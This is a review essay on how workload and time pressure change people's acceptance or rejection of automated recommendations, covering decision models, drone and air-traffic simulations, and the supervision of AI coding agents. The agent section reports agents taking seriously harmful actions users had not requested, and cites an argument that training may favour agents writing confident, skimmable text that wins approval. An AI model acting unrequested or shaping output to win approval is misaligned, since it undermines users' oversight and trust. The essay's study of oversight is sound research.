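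The short deadline did not hurt accuracy on non-targets. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people missed some of the features, and a person can call a ship a target only after finding enough of them. By the same logic, a hurried supervisor who approves a plan only after finding enough points in its favour will wrongly reject more good plans, while one who approves any plan unless they find a fault will wrongly accept more bad ones.

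In their review of such experiments, Boag and colleagues report that thresholds fell in every study that increased time pressure, whether the researchers shortened the deadline, added items or told people to hurry. Lower thresholds make both errors more common, but time pressure could also have a further effect that favours one of them. When people judge whether two aircraft will come too close, time pressure makes them readier to say yes, so they raise more false alarms and miss fewer conflicts. If refusing a plan seems the safe answer, the same tendency would lead a hurried supervisor to refuse too many good ones. However, the participants were judging the aircraft themselves and had no recommendation to refuse.

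### Sharing attention with another task

Strickland and colleagues used the ship task to test whether a second demand slows the processing of evidence. They had 36 students classify three ships every nine seconds through simulated fog. A ship was a target if it had at least four of seven features. In some blocks, participants also had to remember to give a different response to any ship with both a lifeboat and a flag. The analysis included 35 of the students.

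The memory task made people less accurate on the ordinary ships, even though these were no harder to judge than before. Accuracy on targets fell by 7 percentage points in the first session and by about one point in the second. Accuracy on non-targets fell by about one point in both. Correct answers also generally took longer. In the fitted model, the drift rate for the right answer on target ships fell from 2.48 to 2.32, and the gap between the drift rates for right and wrong answers narrowed. People had diverted some of their capacity to watching for lifeboats and flags.

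They had also become more cautious. In the first session, the threshold for calling a ship a target rose from 2.00 to 2.32, probably because a slower routine answer leaves more time to notice a ship that needs the special response. The full model reproduced the whole slowdown on target ships. It reproduced only 54% of the slowdown with the drift rates restored to their earlier values, and only 39% with the thresholds restored. The threshold for non-targets did not rise in that session, which may help explain why people missed so many more targets. A supervisor with more on their mind may therefore answer more slowly and demand more evidence for one answer than for the other.

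This finding counts against the strong reading, on which load leaves people's ability to combine evidence intact. Occasionally looking away from the ships would not produce the whole pattern, because in the diffusion model a person who gathers no evidence half of the time, but keeps what they already have, takes twice as long and is just as accurate. A narrower gap between the drift rates means that the person processes the evidence less well. They could still be overlooking some features rather than weighing them wrongly, and the change in this experiment was modest.

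Experiments with simulated air traffic gave similar results. In Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2019), *Cognitive control and capacity for prospective memory in complex dynamic environments*, people looked for conflicts between aircraft while also remembering to do something else later. The memory task led them to require more evidence before deciding, but the increase was smaller when time was short. They first met the extra demands by putting in more effort overall. Once the demands exceeded their capacity, the effort they spent keeping up with the aircraft left less for the memory task.

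A companion paper, *Strategic attention and decision control support prospective memory* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), measured how well people processed the evidence separately from how much processing they did. It found that people processed the evidence less well under high time pressure and when they had something to remember, but better for whichever task had priority. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025) reports that time pressure can also make people less able to stay ready for infrequent but critical events, and that having to stay ready for them makes people process their main task less well.

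### How people come to disregard correct advice

None of those participants received advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted the race model to decisions by people who did. Their 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, and had up to eight seconds for each one. For half of the decisions, a label beside each aircraft showed an automated aid's answer, which was right 90% of the time.

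| | Right answers with the aid | Right answers on matched decisions without it | Mean time for a right answer, with the aid and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s and 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s and 2.02 s |

Participants therefore rejected 6% of correct advice and accepted 27% of wrong advice. Missed responses hardly affect these figures, because they occurred on only 0.17% of trials and the analysis excluded them.

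Rejecting 6% of correct advice was not necessarily too much. The participants' bonus formula added one point for each right answer, subtracted one for rejecting correct advice and subtracted nine for accepting wrong advice. Participants did not know the exact weights, but the instructions told them which error would reduce their bonus much more. Compared with a right answer, rejecting correct advice left them two points worse off, and accepting wrong advice left them ten points worse off. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, someone who is right 89% of the time unaided would score best by rejecting roughly 7% of correct advice and accepting roughly 16% of wrong advice. By that standard, the participants accepted the aid's advice too often.

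Strickland and colleagues also used the model to examine how the advice worked. It could have made evidence build up faster for the recommended answer, made it build up more slowly for the opposite answer, or changed the thresholds. They found that it mainly slowed the evidence for the opposite answer. It sped up the evidence for the recommended answer only a little and barely changed the thresholds. They think this suits an imperfect aid, because the advice makes a mistake less likely but can't trigger an answer by itself, so the person still has to look at the aircraft.

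In this invented example, correct advice stops a supervisor from rejecting a good plan. The supervisor decides when the total evidence for either accepting or rejecting the plan reaches 3. The total for accepting starts at 0.5 and rises by 2 per second, so it reaches 3 after 1.25 seconds. The total for rejecting happens to start at 1.8 and rises by 1 per second, so without advice it would get there first, after 1.2 seconds. Correct advice slows the total for rejecting to 0.6 per second. It now needs 2 seconds, so the supervisor accepts the plan.

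If the supervisor is in a hurry and lowers both thresholds to 2, accepting takes 0.75 seconds but rejecting takes only 0.33. The supervisor wrongly rejects the plan because rejecting had a head start and the advice had too little time to overcome it. If the thresholds stay at 3 but another task slows the growth of the total for accepting to 1.2 per second, accepting takes 2.08 seconds and rejecting takes 2. The supervisor again rejects the plan, but takes six times as long as in the hurried case. If accepting had the head start instead, hurry could just as easily lead the supervisor to accept a bad plan. Strickland and colleagues did not vary the load, so their experiment does not show how often either happens.

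Their results suggest that an imperfect aid may do little to help people who are short of time. Correct advice did not make people faster, and those who overcame wrong advice took almost half a second longer. The paper warns that this delay could be a problem under high time pressure.

People may use a more reliable aid differently. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a similar task. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but the more reliable aid's advice added directly to the evidence total for the recommended answer. People who trusted an aid more tended to show more of this direct effect. The effect should make wrongful rejections rarer, but wrongful acceptances more common when the aid fails. Advice can also bias people before they look at the evidence. Boag and colleagues describe an experiment in which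 a cue gave the correct diagnosis for a medical image 65% of the time, and people started out leaning towards the diagnosis it indicated.

### How far the models reach

The models were fitted to single judgements with a clear beginning, most of which took a few seconds. Boag and colleagues report good fits for average times of two to ten seconds, and cite simulations in which the models gave sensible results for multi-step decisions of up to 7.4 seconds. The operators of the four strike drones in MAUVE needed more than 80 seconds on average to deal with a vehicle, and someone comparing schedules may open a screen, edit a plan and change their mind. A single drift rate is unlikely to describe all of those steps.

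When requests queue, it is harder to tell when a decision began. If a request waits for a minute and the supervisor then answers it in five seconds, the log may show 65 seconds, making a hasty answer look slow. In one ship experiment that Boag and colleagues review, the researchers could time each answer from when the ship appeared or from the participant's previous answer, and the wrong choice made the model fit very badly.

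Students made up all or much of the sample in the experiments with participant details. The 36 people in the ship experiment were undergraduates with an average age of just under 22, and the aircraft experiment recruited psychology students and members of the public. Experienced operators may process evidence faster or know better when to be cautious, so the direction of these effects is more likely to apply to them than the size.

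The estimates also depend on the assumptions researchers make when they fit a model. A higher threshold and a lower drift rate both slow people down, and with few decisions per person it can be hard to tell how much each contributed. The model of the ship task had 29 adjustable quantities for each participant. Researchers rule out some combinations. For instance, they don't let the threshold depend on whether a ship is a target, because participants would have to know the answer before deciding. They can also simulate answers from known values and check that the fitting procedure recovers them. Two reasonable models may still give different results. Strickland and colleagues mention an earlier study of a simpler task in which the diffusion model indicated that the task shared some capacity with a memory task, but the race model fitted better and indicated no sharing.

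When a supervisor refuses requests without reading them, the refusals distort these estimates, as they do d′. They appear in the log as very fast refusals among answers of normal speed. A researcher who fits a single threshold and starting point to all the answers may wrongly conclude that the supervisor has become less cautious about the requests they do read, or more inclined to refuse them.

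## Experiments on operators, hurried judges and clinicians

Supervisors usually have requests waiting and other work to do, rather than one short decision at a time, and the advice they get may already be out of date. Simulations that reproduce these conditions measure individual judgements in less detail than the ship and aircraft tasks do. Many record only how often people followed recommendations, so readers may have to calculate which error became more common.

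### Cancelled targets in the four-drone simulation

Cummings and Mitchell used MAUVE mainly to study delays and scheduling, but they also counted how often operators made the more serious error of letting a drone destroy a cancelled target. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the strike list during a session and announced the change in a chat message, which an operator could miss or forget. The 12 participants destroyed one cancelled target in the sessions with 7 replanning events and seven in the sessions with 13.

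Operators also had more chances to make this mistake in the harder session, nominally three each instead of two. The error rate was therefore about 4% in the easier session and 19% in the harder one. These rates are approximate because an operator could make the mistake only after a drone reached the target.

A strike on a cancelled target could be a wrongful acceptance only in the most automated version of the software, in which the drones fired unless the operator objected. Even then, it could instead have been a lapse with the same effect. In the other three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons by hand, so there was no recommendation to accept.

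Cummings and Mitchell suspect that people using the veto version showed automation bias, a failure to look for evidence against what the computer proposes. These participants answered questions about the current situation better than anyone else, yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than the users of two other versions. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) similarly reports that the veto version in this experiment had the best results on several measures but led to more strikes on friendly targets. However, users of the least automated version, who had only a table of times, also made more of these errors. With three people per version, the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

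The experiment does not separate the effect of workload from the effect of having more information to assess. The extra events in the harder session included new threats, new targets, changed orders and system failures, which gave operators more to find out as well as more to do. But difficulty in weighing evidence is an unlikely cause of the wrong strikes, because a message cancelling a target is clear to anyone who reads and remembers it. Operators more probably missed the message or forgot it while dealing with something else.

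When overloaded, operators coped in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four going, left one drone circling for almost five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. This compares only two people, but it suggests that a supervisor may do better by deliberately neglecting some vehicles for a while. A log would record any requests from those vehicles as lapses, even though the supervisor ignored them as part of a sensible plan.

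### More side tasks, but the same requests

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) increased the workload without changing the two main kinds of request. Each of 101 students supervised four simulated drones for an hour. In the weapon task, they had 20 seconds to check whether software had correctly marked the hostile tanks in a blurred picture, and to authorise or refuse a strike. In the image task, they had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among about two dozen green symbols and choose from eight possible answers. The software recommended an answer in both tasks and was right 80% of the time.

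Half of the students had few side tasks, such as comparing pairs of digits, responding to radio calls and looking up information for the chat window. The other half got these tasks about eight times as often. The weapon and image requests were equally frequent for both groups.

| | Few side tasks | Many side tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 46 | 57 |
| Recommendations followed, weapon task | 75.4% | 70.5% |
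| Recommendations followed, image task | about 76% | about 75% |
| Right answers, both tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Requests never opened, average per task | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, report that busy people followed the software less on the weapon task, the harder of the two. They had expected busy people to rely on it more to save effort, since it was fairly reliable.

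Following fewer recommendations is harmless if the neglected ones are wrong, but that was probably not the case here. The weapon task has only two answers, so anyone who refuses a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. Let x be the share of all requests on which people followed a correct recommendation, and y the share on which they followed a wrong one. If people answer every request, then

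share followed = x + y

accuracy = x + (0.20 − y)

and therefore

x = (share followed + accuracy − 0.20) / 2

When participants were busier, the share of recommendations they followed fell by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy across both tasks fell by 3.8 points, and Lin thought the weapon task had suffered more than the image task. Even if accuracy on the weapon task fell by only 3.8 points, the share of recommendations that were correct and followed fell by about 4.4 points, and the share that were wrong and followed fell by about 0.5. Nearly all of the recommendations that busy participants stopped following were therefore correct. Since 80% of recommendations were correct, busy participants failed to follow an additional 5% or so of the correct ones.

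Some of those failures were lapses. Where the system required consent, Lin's formula counted a request that timed out as a failure to follow the software. Busy participants left more than twice as many requests unopened, so they would have seemed less reliant even if load had not changed how they judged the requests they opened. The other half of the participants had a veto arrangement, and their formula does not count time-outs. If lapses explained the whole drop in reliance, it should have occurred mainly among participants whose consent was required. Lin reports that load and the approval arrangement each affected how often people followed the software, but does not report an interaction between them.

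Among the busy students, those who described themselves as more conscientious followed fewer recommendations in the weapon task (a correlation of −0.37), although they also left fewer requests unopened (−0.29). They must therefore have refused more of the recommendations they looked at, and doing so did not make them more accurate. The less busy students showed neither pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that conscientious people responded to the pressure by taking charge personally. This is the experiment's best sign that load can lead people to actively refuse good advice, but Lin and colleagues tested many correlations, and some would look meaningful by chance.

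Distrust does not seem to be the reason, because busy participants rated their trust in the software about the same as the others did, and trust ratings did not predict how often people followed it. Participants gave the right answer on 75.7% of weapon requests, but would have been right on 80% if they had accepted every recommendation.

Of the experiments on several vehicles, Lin's best separates the effect of load from that of difficult evidence. It varied load in both a harder and an easier task. Higher load reduced reliance in the harder task and hardly changed it in the easier one. But the tasks also differed in their time limits, the number of possible answers and the kind of judgement they required. Reliance may have fallen more in the harder task because it allowed 20 seconds instead of 30.

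The same research group later gave 131 students a quieter, two-hour version of the job, with only about two tasks a minute. Participants rated their workload at an average of 36 out of 100, but they followed the software less and less on the weapon task, especially if their software was right 60% of the time rather than 87%. After about 45 minutes, they also left more requests unopened. The researchers suggest that checking the software's recommendations takes effort, so people do it less as they tire. People who have plenty of time can therefore come to rely less on correct advice, so a falling acceptance rate towards the end of a shift is poor evidence of overwork.

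### Four or eight drones in a search for survivors

The tornado experiment by Hartzler and colleagues has an advantage over Lin's because it recorded responses to good and poor recommendations separately. Good recommendations showed a clear path from a drone carrying supplies to a survivor who needed them, while poor ones might send the drone out of the search area or through smoke. Participants who read the recommendations accepted good ones almost three times as often as poor ones.

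Participants' answers did not change significantly when they flew eight drones instead of four. But few of them seem to have been short of time, and a modest change could easily go undetected in a sample of 28.

The most informative cases are the sets of recommendations that participants answered without reading. The software offered two to four paths at a time, and a participant could reject or accept the whole set. If the participant accepted, the software picked one of the paths at random. Participants answered 119 of the 841 sets without reading them, and rejected 96 of those. Hartzler and colleagues warn that a much heavier workload would force people to accept recommendations unread even when they don't trust them, but their own participants mostly rejected the sets they hadn't read.

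Rejecting unread sets was probably sensible in this game. Poor recommendations made up half of each mission, so an unread set was about as likely to be good as bad, and the better choice depended on which mistake did more harm. Accepting a bad path could damage a drone, whereas a participant who rejected a good path could still draw a route by hand. If the software had been right nine times out of ten, the same people might well have accepted most sets unread.

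Waiting also made good recommendations worse. The software calculated each path from the drone's current position and did not update it as the drone flew on. If a participant accepted the path half a minute later, the drone had to fly back to where it had been before it could start on the new route. A busy supervisor might therefore be right to reject a recommendation that was correct when it arrived. Experimenters who label recommendations as correct in advance will count such refusals as wrongful rejections, and will find more of them under heavy workload because people answer later.

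### Faces on screen for two seconds

Other experiments put people under time pressure without giving them several agents to supervise. These can test whether hurry in general makes people refuse advice, but not what happens when several requests need attention at once.

The 129 participants in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues saw each pair of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. According to earlier studies, people without a time limit usually take five or six seconds, so participants were really rushed only on the two-second pairs. They gave a first answer, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

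The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%. The improvement was largest for the two-second pairs. People also changed their answers more often on those pairs (17.7% of cases) than on the ten-second pairs (14.8%). Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the system.

The increase comes mostly from poorer first answers, as Hua and colleagues partly acknowledge. By the published averages, about 63% of first answers were right after two seconds of looking and 68% after ten. People who looked for only two seconds therefore disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch to its answer. They switched in about half of these disagreements, as did people who looked for ten seconds. Someone who has seen less ought to give the system's answer more weight, so these results are not evidence that hurry made people too deferential.

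Wrongful rejection was common whatever the viewing time. Participants' final answers were wrong on 21.1% of 10,062 trials, or about 2,120. The system was wrong on only 774 trials, so on at least 1,350 trials people insisted on a wrong answer although the system had given them the right one. They therefore wrongly rejected between 15% and 23% of its correct answers. Time pressure can explain very little of this. The final error rate was 22.4% for the two-second pairs and 20.2% for the ten-second pairs. Even if all the additional errors were wrongful rejections, the rate of wrongful rejection would have been only about 2.4 percentage points higher for the two-second pairs.

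Confidence mattered more than viewing time. When the system was right, participants changed 30% of first answers they had called a guess, but only 7% of those they had called definite. People can therefore reject good advice because they are sure of a wrong answer, even when they aren't rushed.

Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes. Seeing the system's wrong answer cut accuracy by 44% for the two-second pairs and by 31% for the ten-second pairs. This difference was in the predicted direction but not significant, and each person had only two such trials at each speed.

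Participants could take as long as they liked to answer after the photographs disappeared. Those who had seen a pair for only two seconds had less information, but plenty of time to combine it with the advice. By contrast, an overworked supervisor often has all the information on screen but too little time to use it.

The shorter deadline in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment comes closer to that position. It made people less accurate at the same task, which is better evidence than the face experiment that lack of time harms answers to recommendations. However, accuracy here depends on both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice, so the overall fall does not show that people leaned towards either error.

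*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, an earlier experiment, compared advice that people saw from the start with advice that appeared after they had made a first decision. With the second arrangement, which resembles the one in the face experiment, people under time pressure relied slightly more on the AI when they should not have, which suggests a shift towards wrong acceptance. According to the paper, this probably depends on how much pressure people felt before and after they saw the advice. People under time pressure also decided faster when they had the advice from the start.

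The pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and *Stuck on Suggestions* also relied more on an AI's advice under time pressure. These results, from people judging faces and tissue samples, contradict any general rule that hurry alone makes people reject recommendations.

These experiments do not rule out that overworked supervisors sometimes wrongly reject recommendations. In the face experiment, for example, agreeing with the system took no more effort than disagreeing, the system was usually right, and no other request was waiting. A drone operator who accepts a new schedule, by contrast, may have to deal with its consequences for the next ten minutes. Cancelling leaves the current schedule in place, so the balance of effort and risk may favour refusal.

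### Reminders that clinicians decline

Hospitals and clinics provide far more data on refused recommendations than any laboratory. Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013, including prescription warnings and reminders about recommended care. They wanted to know whether clinicians ignored alerts because they were overloaded or had become used to them.

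Each additional reminder in a visit reduced the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder by 30%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders reduced it by 10%. But clinicians with a heavier total workload, measured by their numbers of patients and visits, did not accept fewer alerts.

Limited time per visit could produce this pattern. If each extra reminder reduces every reminder's chance of acceptance by 30%, a visit with two reminders will lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as a visit with one, three reminders to 1.47 times as many, and four to 1.37 times. Clinicians would therefore accept about the same number per visit with two, three or four reminders, and fewer with more than four. A daily patient count would not reveal this shortage of time, just as a four-hour average can hide a burst of requests to a drone operator.

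The records do not show how many of the refusals were errors. A reminder to arrange a screening test may follow the guideline but be wrong for a patient who had the test elsewhere last month. A clinician may also reasonably postpone the test if the patient has come in with chest pain. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also have more urgent problems, so the proportion of reminders that clinicians should accept immediately may fall as the number of reminders rises.

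Clinicians' low acceptance rate for repeated reminders could come from fatigue, sound judgement or both. A reminder often comes back because nobody acted on it the first time, sometimes for good reason, so repeats will include a larger share of reminders that clinicians were right to decline.

Suppose clinicians accept 50 of 100 reminders in quiet visits and 35 of 100 in crowded ones. If 60 reminders in each group deserved acceptance, clinicians wrongly rejected at least 10 in the quiet visits and at least 25 in the crowded ones. If only 40 deserved it in the crowded visits, clinicians wrongly rejected at least 5 there and may have made fewer wrongful rejections than in the quiet visits. To find out which case is closer to the truth, reviewers would have to judge each reminder from the patient's record without knowing the clinician's answer or how busy the visit was.

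The observational study could not isolate the effect of load, because reminders were not randomly assigned to visits and the visits with the most reminders also involved the most complicated patients.

### Which error increased, and how well load was isolated

| Study | What increased the load | What changed | Was the evidence kept the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | More side tasks | Fewer correct recommendations followed in the harder task, partly because of lapses | Yes, for the weapon and image requests |
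| Ancker and colleagues | More reminders per visit | Fewer reminders accepted, but nobody checked which were correct | No, patients differed |
| Hartzler and colleagues | Eight drones instead of four | No significant change in either error | Partly, but the search area grew |
| Tatasciore and Loft | A limit of 12 seconds instead of 25 | Less accurate answers to advice overall | Yes, but with less time to examine it |
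| Hua and colleagues | Two seconds to view faces instead of ten | More switching to the system's answer, little change in wrongful rejection | No, people saw less |
| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | Time pressure on each decision | Slightly more wrongful acceptance when advice came second | Partly, as pressure may have varied between phases |
| Cummings and Mitchell | More replanning events | More strikes on cancelled targets, some of them wrongful acceptances | No, the situation changed more often |

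The source of the pressure may explain some of the disagreement. In the face experiment, time ran short while people were already looking at the case. This left them with weak evidence of their own, and the system's answer was a convenient substitute. In Lin's simulation and in the clinics, the load came from other tasks. People often didn't get to the request, so they read neither the advice nor the evidence.

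The experiments also differ in how reliable the systems were, which could matter as much. The facial recognition system was right 92% of the time, Lin's software 80% of the time, and the flight paths in the search for survivors about half the time. This order fits the expectation that people short of time will accept advice from reliable systems and refuse it from unreliable ones. But no one has varied both load and reliability enough in a single task to test this.

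The evidence that higher load makes supervisors of several vehicles wrongly reject more recommendations therefore comes mainly from Lin's experiment with students. Under higher load, the students wrongly rejected about an additional one in twenty correct recommendations, but an unknown part of that increase was requests they never opened.

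## Approving the actions of AI agents

A developer who runs several coding agents at once has much the same job as Lin's students, except that the requests come from software sessions instead of drones. Before an agent starts, it may present a plan for approval. While it works, it asks permission for individual actions, such as running a shell command, an instruction to the computer that might list files or delete them. At the end, it delivers code or a document for the developer to review. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

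### Agents that wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents spent six times as many hours in interactive sessions as Anthropic's employees worked. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee describing the job.

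Agents can spend most of a session waiting even when their users aren't overloaded, because agents also wait while users are in meetings or asleep. For example, if an employee starts an agent before lunch, the agent finishes after ten minutes, and the employee reads the result 40 minutes later, the agent has waited for 80% of the session although the employee was not short of time. To calculate utilisation, researchers would also need to know what the employees were doing while the agents waited.

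The amount of material agents produce is better evidence that supervising them demands more time than people have. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through less than a tenth of their agents' weekly output.

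Employees can supervise well without reading all of this, since much of an agent's intermediate output matters little if the result is right. But they have to decide what to skip before they know what it contains, and the agents don't help them choose. One engineer whom Hochstein quotes compares the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they were bleeding. The engineer has to open each request to find out whether it matters, so trivial requests take time away from urgent ones.

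The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents also rose, from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These figures measure taskload and delay at one unusual company, not how often its employees gave an agent the wrong answer.

### What developers find demanding

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave this rating to checking code they had not written (59%), keeping track of what had changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Keeping track of changes is the closest measure here of the difficulty of supervising several agents,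 although a single agent that edits many files can cause the same problem.

Almost two-thirds of the developers surveyed (64%) said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. General carelessness doesn't explain this well. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant.

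Lack of time may be part of the reason, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Developers who found some supervision activities more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. But the survey can't show which came first, because someone who doesn't understand the code will probably find supervision harder.

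Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

Approving an action unread is an error only if the action was wrong, and the survey did not measure how many of the actions approved unread were wrong. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

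### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that counted wrong answers to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment instead of on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

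Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and the other 910 (86.4%) wrongly approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Testers probably approved the command without reading it, though some may have read it without understanding it, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Difficulty in combining evidence is unlikely to explain most of these errors, because the danger was visible in the command itself, and an automated classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

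The decline over a session also explains few of the errors. If testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 wrongful acceptances, or 4%. Most testers would have approved the dangerous command even near the start, before a long series of prompts could wear them down. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, but the experiment could not detect that.

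### What could cause the decline

Anthropic suggests that reviewing prompts can become habitual, which would produce this pattern. Fatigue would also produce it, but fatigue depends more on how long someone has been working than on how many prompts they have answered. An experimenter could compare a group that answers 50 prompts in half an hour with a group that answers 50 in two hours. If fatigue is the main cause, the two-hour group should do worse.

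The rate could also fall without any tester changing their behavior. Suppose half the testers read with some care and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click through and block 5%. Early in the session, together they block 17%. If the careful testers work so slowly that only the hasty ones get past 50 prompts, the later rate is 5%. To avoid this problem, every tester would have to answer the same number of prompts. Placing the dangerous command at random would not be enough, because slow testers would never reach the later positions.

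Testers may also have spent less time checking each prompt because they reasonably expected it to be harmless, as anyone might after seeing 50 harmless ones. That expectation was wrong in this case, but it would be just as reasonable for a rested person supervising one agent.

Even if individual testers did change, they did not necessarily become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Sensitivity (d′) also depends on the share of safe commands they accepted, which was not reported. Testers accepted 83% of dangerous commands at first and 95% after 50 prompts. Suppose they accepted 97% of safe commands at first and 99.5% after 50 prompts. Then d′ would have been 1.88 − 0.95 = 0.93 at first and still 0.93 later, and testers would only have become more inclined to approve. An experimenter could easily miss the drop in refusals of safe commands, from three in a hundred to one in two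 hundred.

The experiment can't show how supervising several agents affects a person's decisions, because Anthropic did not vary the number of agents. A tester with four sessions open might approve dangerous commands even more often, or might start refusing any command they had no time to read.

The testers' situation may have raised or lowered the overall rate. Testers lose nothing when an agent deletes a database in a disposable environment, and checking every prompt takes effort, so they had more reason to approve blindly than a developer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that made the classifier the default for many users, so the company had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. An independent replication would be valuable, especially if it also counted how many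 safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked.

Harmful actions also get past people on real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, people who keep manual approval may do different work from those who switch, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison also does not show how busy the users were.

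### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic concludes that they examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a mistake in a plan affects everything the agent does afterwards. But agents may also make more mistakes in their plans, so rejection rates alone don't establish this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user may also reject a plan to get a better version, as an OPS-USERS operator does by editing a schedule.

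For permission prompts, the 97% figure limits how common wrongful rejection can be. If nearly all requested commands are correct, users wrongly reject at most about 3% of the correct ones. Overwork therefore can't be causing many wrongful rejections on average, though a small group of very busy users could still have a much higher rate.

The figure also leaves out commands that users are never asked to approve. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. People who find the prompts too frequent can switch them off, as users of YOLO mode do, instead of rejecting commands.

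The rate of wrongful rejection could be much higher for plans. Suppose users reject 39 of 100 plans. If 35 plans were wrong and users rejected all of them, they also rejected four of the 65 correct plans, or 6%. If only ten were wrong and users rejected all ten, they also rejected 29 of the 90 correct plans, or 32%. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require judging the plans themselves.

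### What a study of wrongful rejection would need

A study of overwork and wrongful rejection should therefore start with plans. Experienced developers who did not know the participants' answers would judge whether each plan was correct, given the user's instructions and the state of the project. The experimenter would randomly assign participants to supervise one agent or four and show both groups the same plans, including some plausible wrong ones.

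The software would have to record requests for revision separately from refusals and lapses, and log when each plan appeared on screen. Participants would also judge the same plans with no other sessions open, half of them before the main session and half after it.

An experiment needs many decisions to detect a change in fairly rare errors. An experimenter would need about 290 decisions on correct plans in each group, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful rejection from 20% to 30%. For permission prompts, detecting a rise from 3% to 6% would take about 750 decisions per group. If each participant handled many requests, the study would need fewer people but more decisions in total, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

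It is also hard to give people the same plans and a reason to care about them. Developers have the most at stake in their own projects, but different projects produce different plans. One compromise would be to recruit developers who maintain the same codebase and have them supervise agents on a copy of it. They would know the code well enough to judge the plans, although a mistake in the copy would still matter less to them than one in the original.

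### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Extra time to review an agent's requests helps supervisors only if they can still judge them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents erode this ability, drawing on earlier research rather than new data. According to the paper, users are overloaded because they have to check the agent's steps while pursuing their own goals, and agents produce reasoning, plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore get into the habit of approving requests without paying attention. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the agent is doing and eventually lose some of the skill they would need to correct it.

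Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse for AI agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such text. Users would then have even less reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it.

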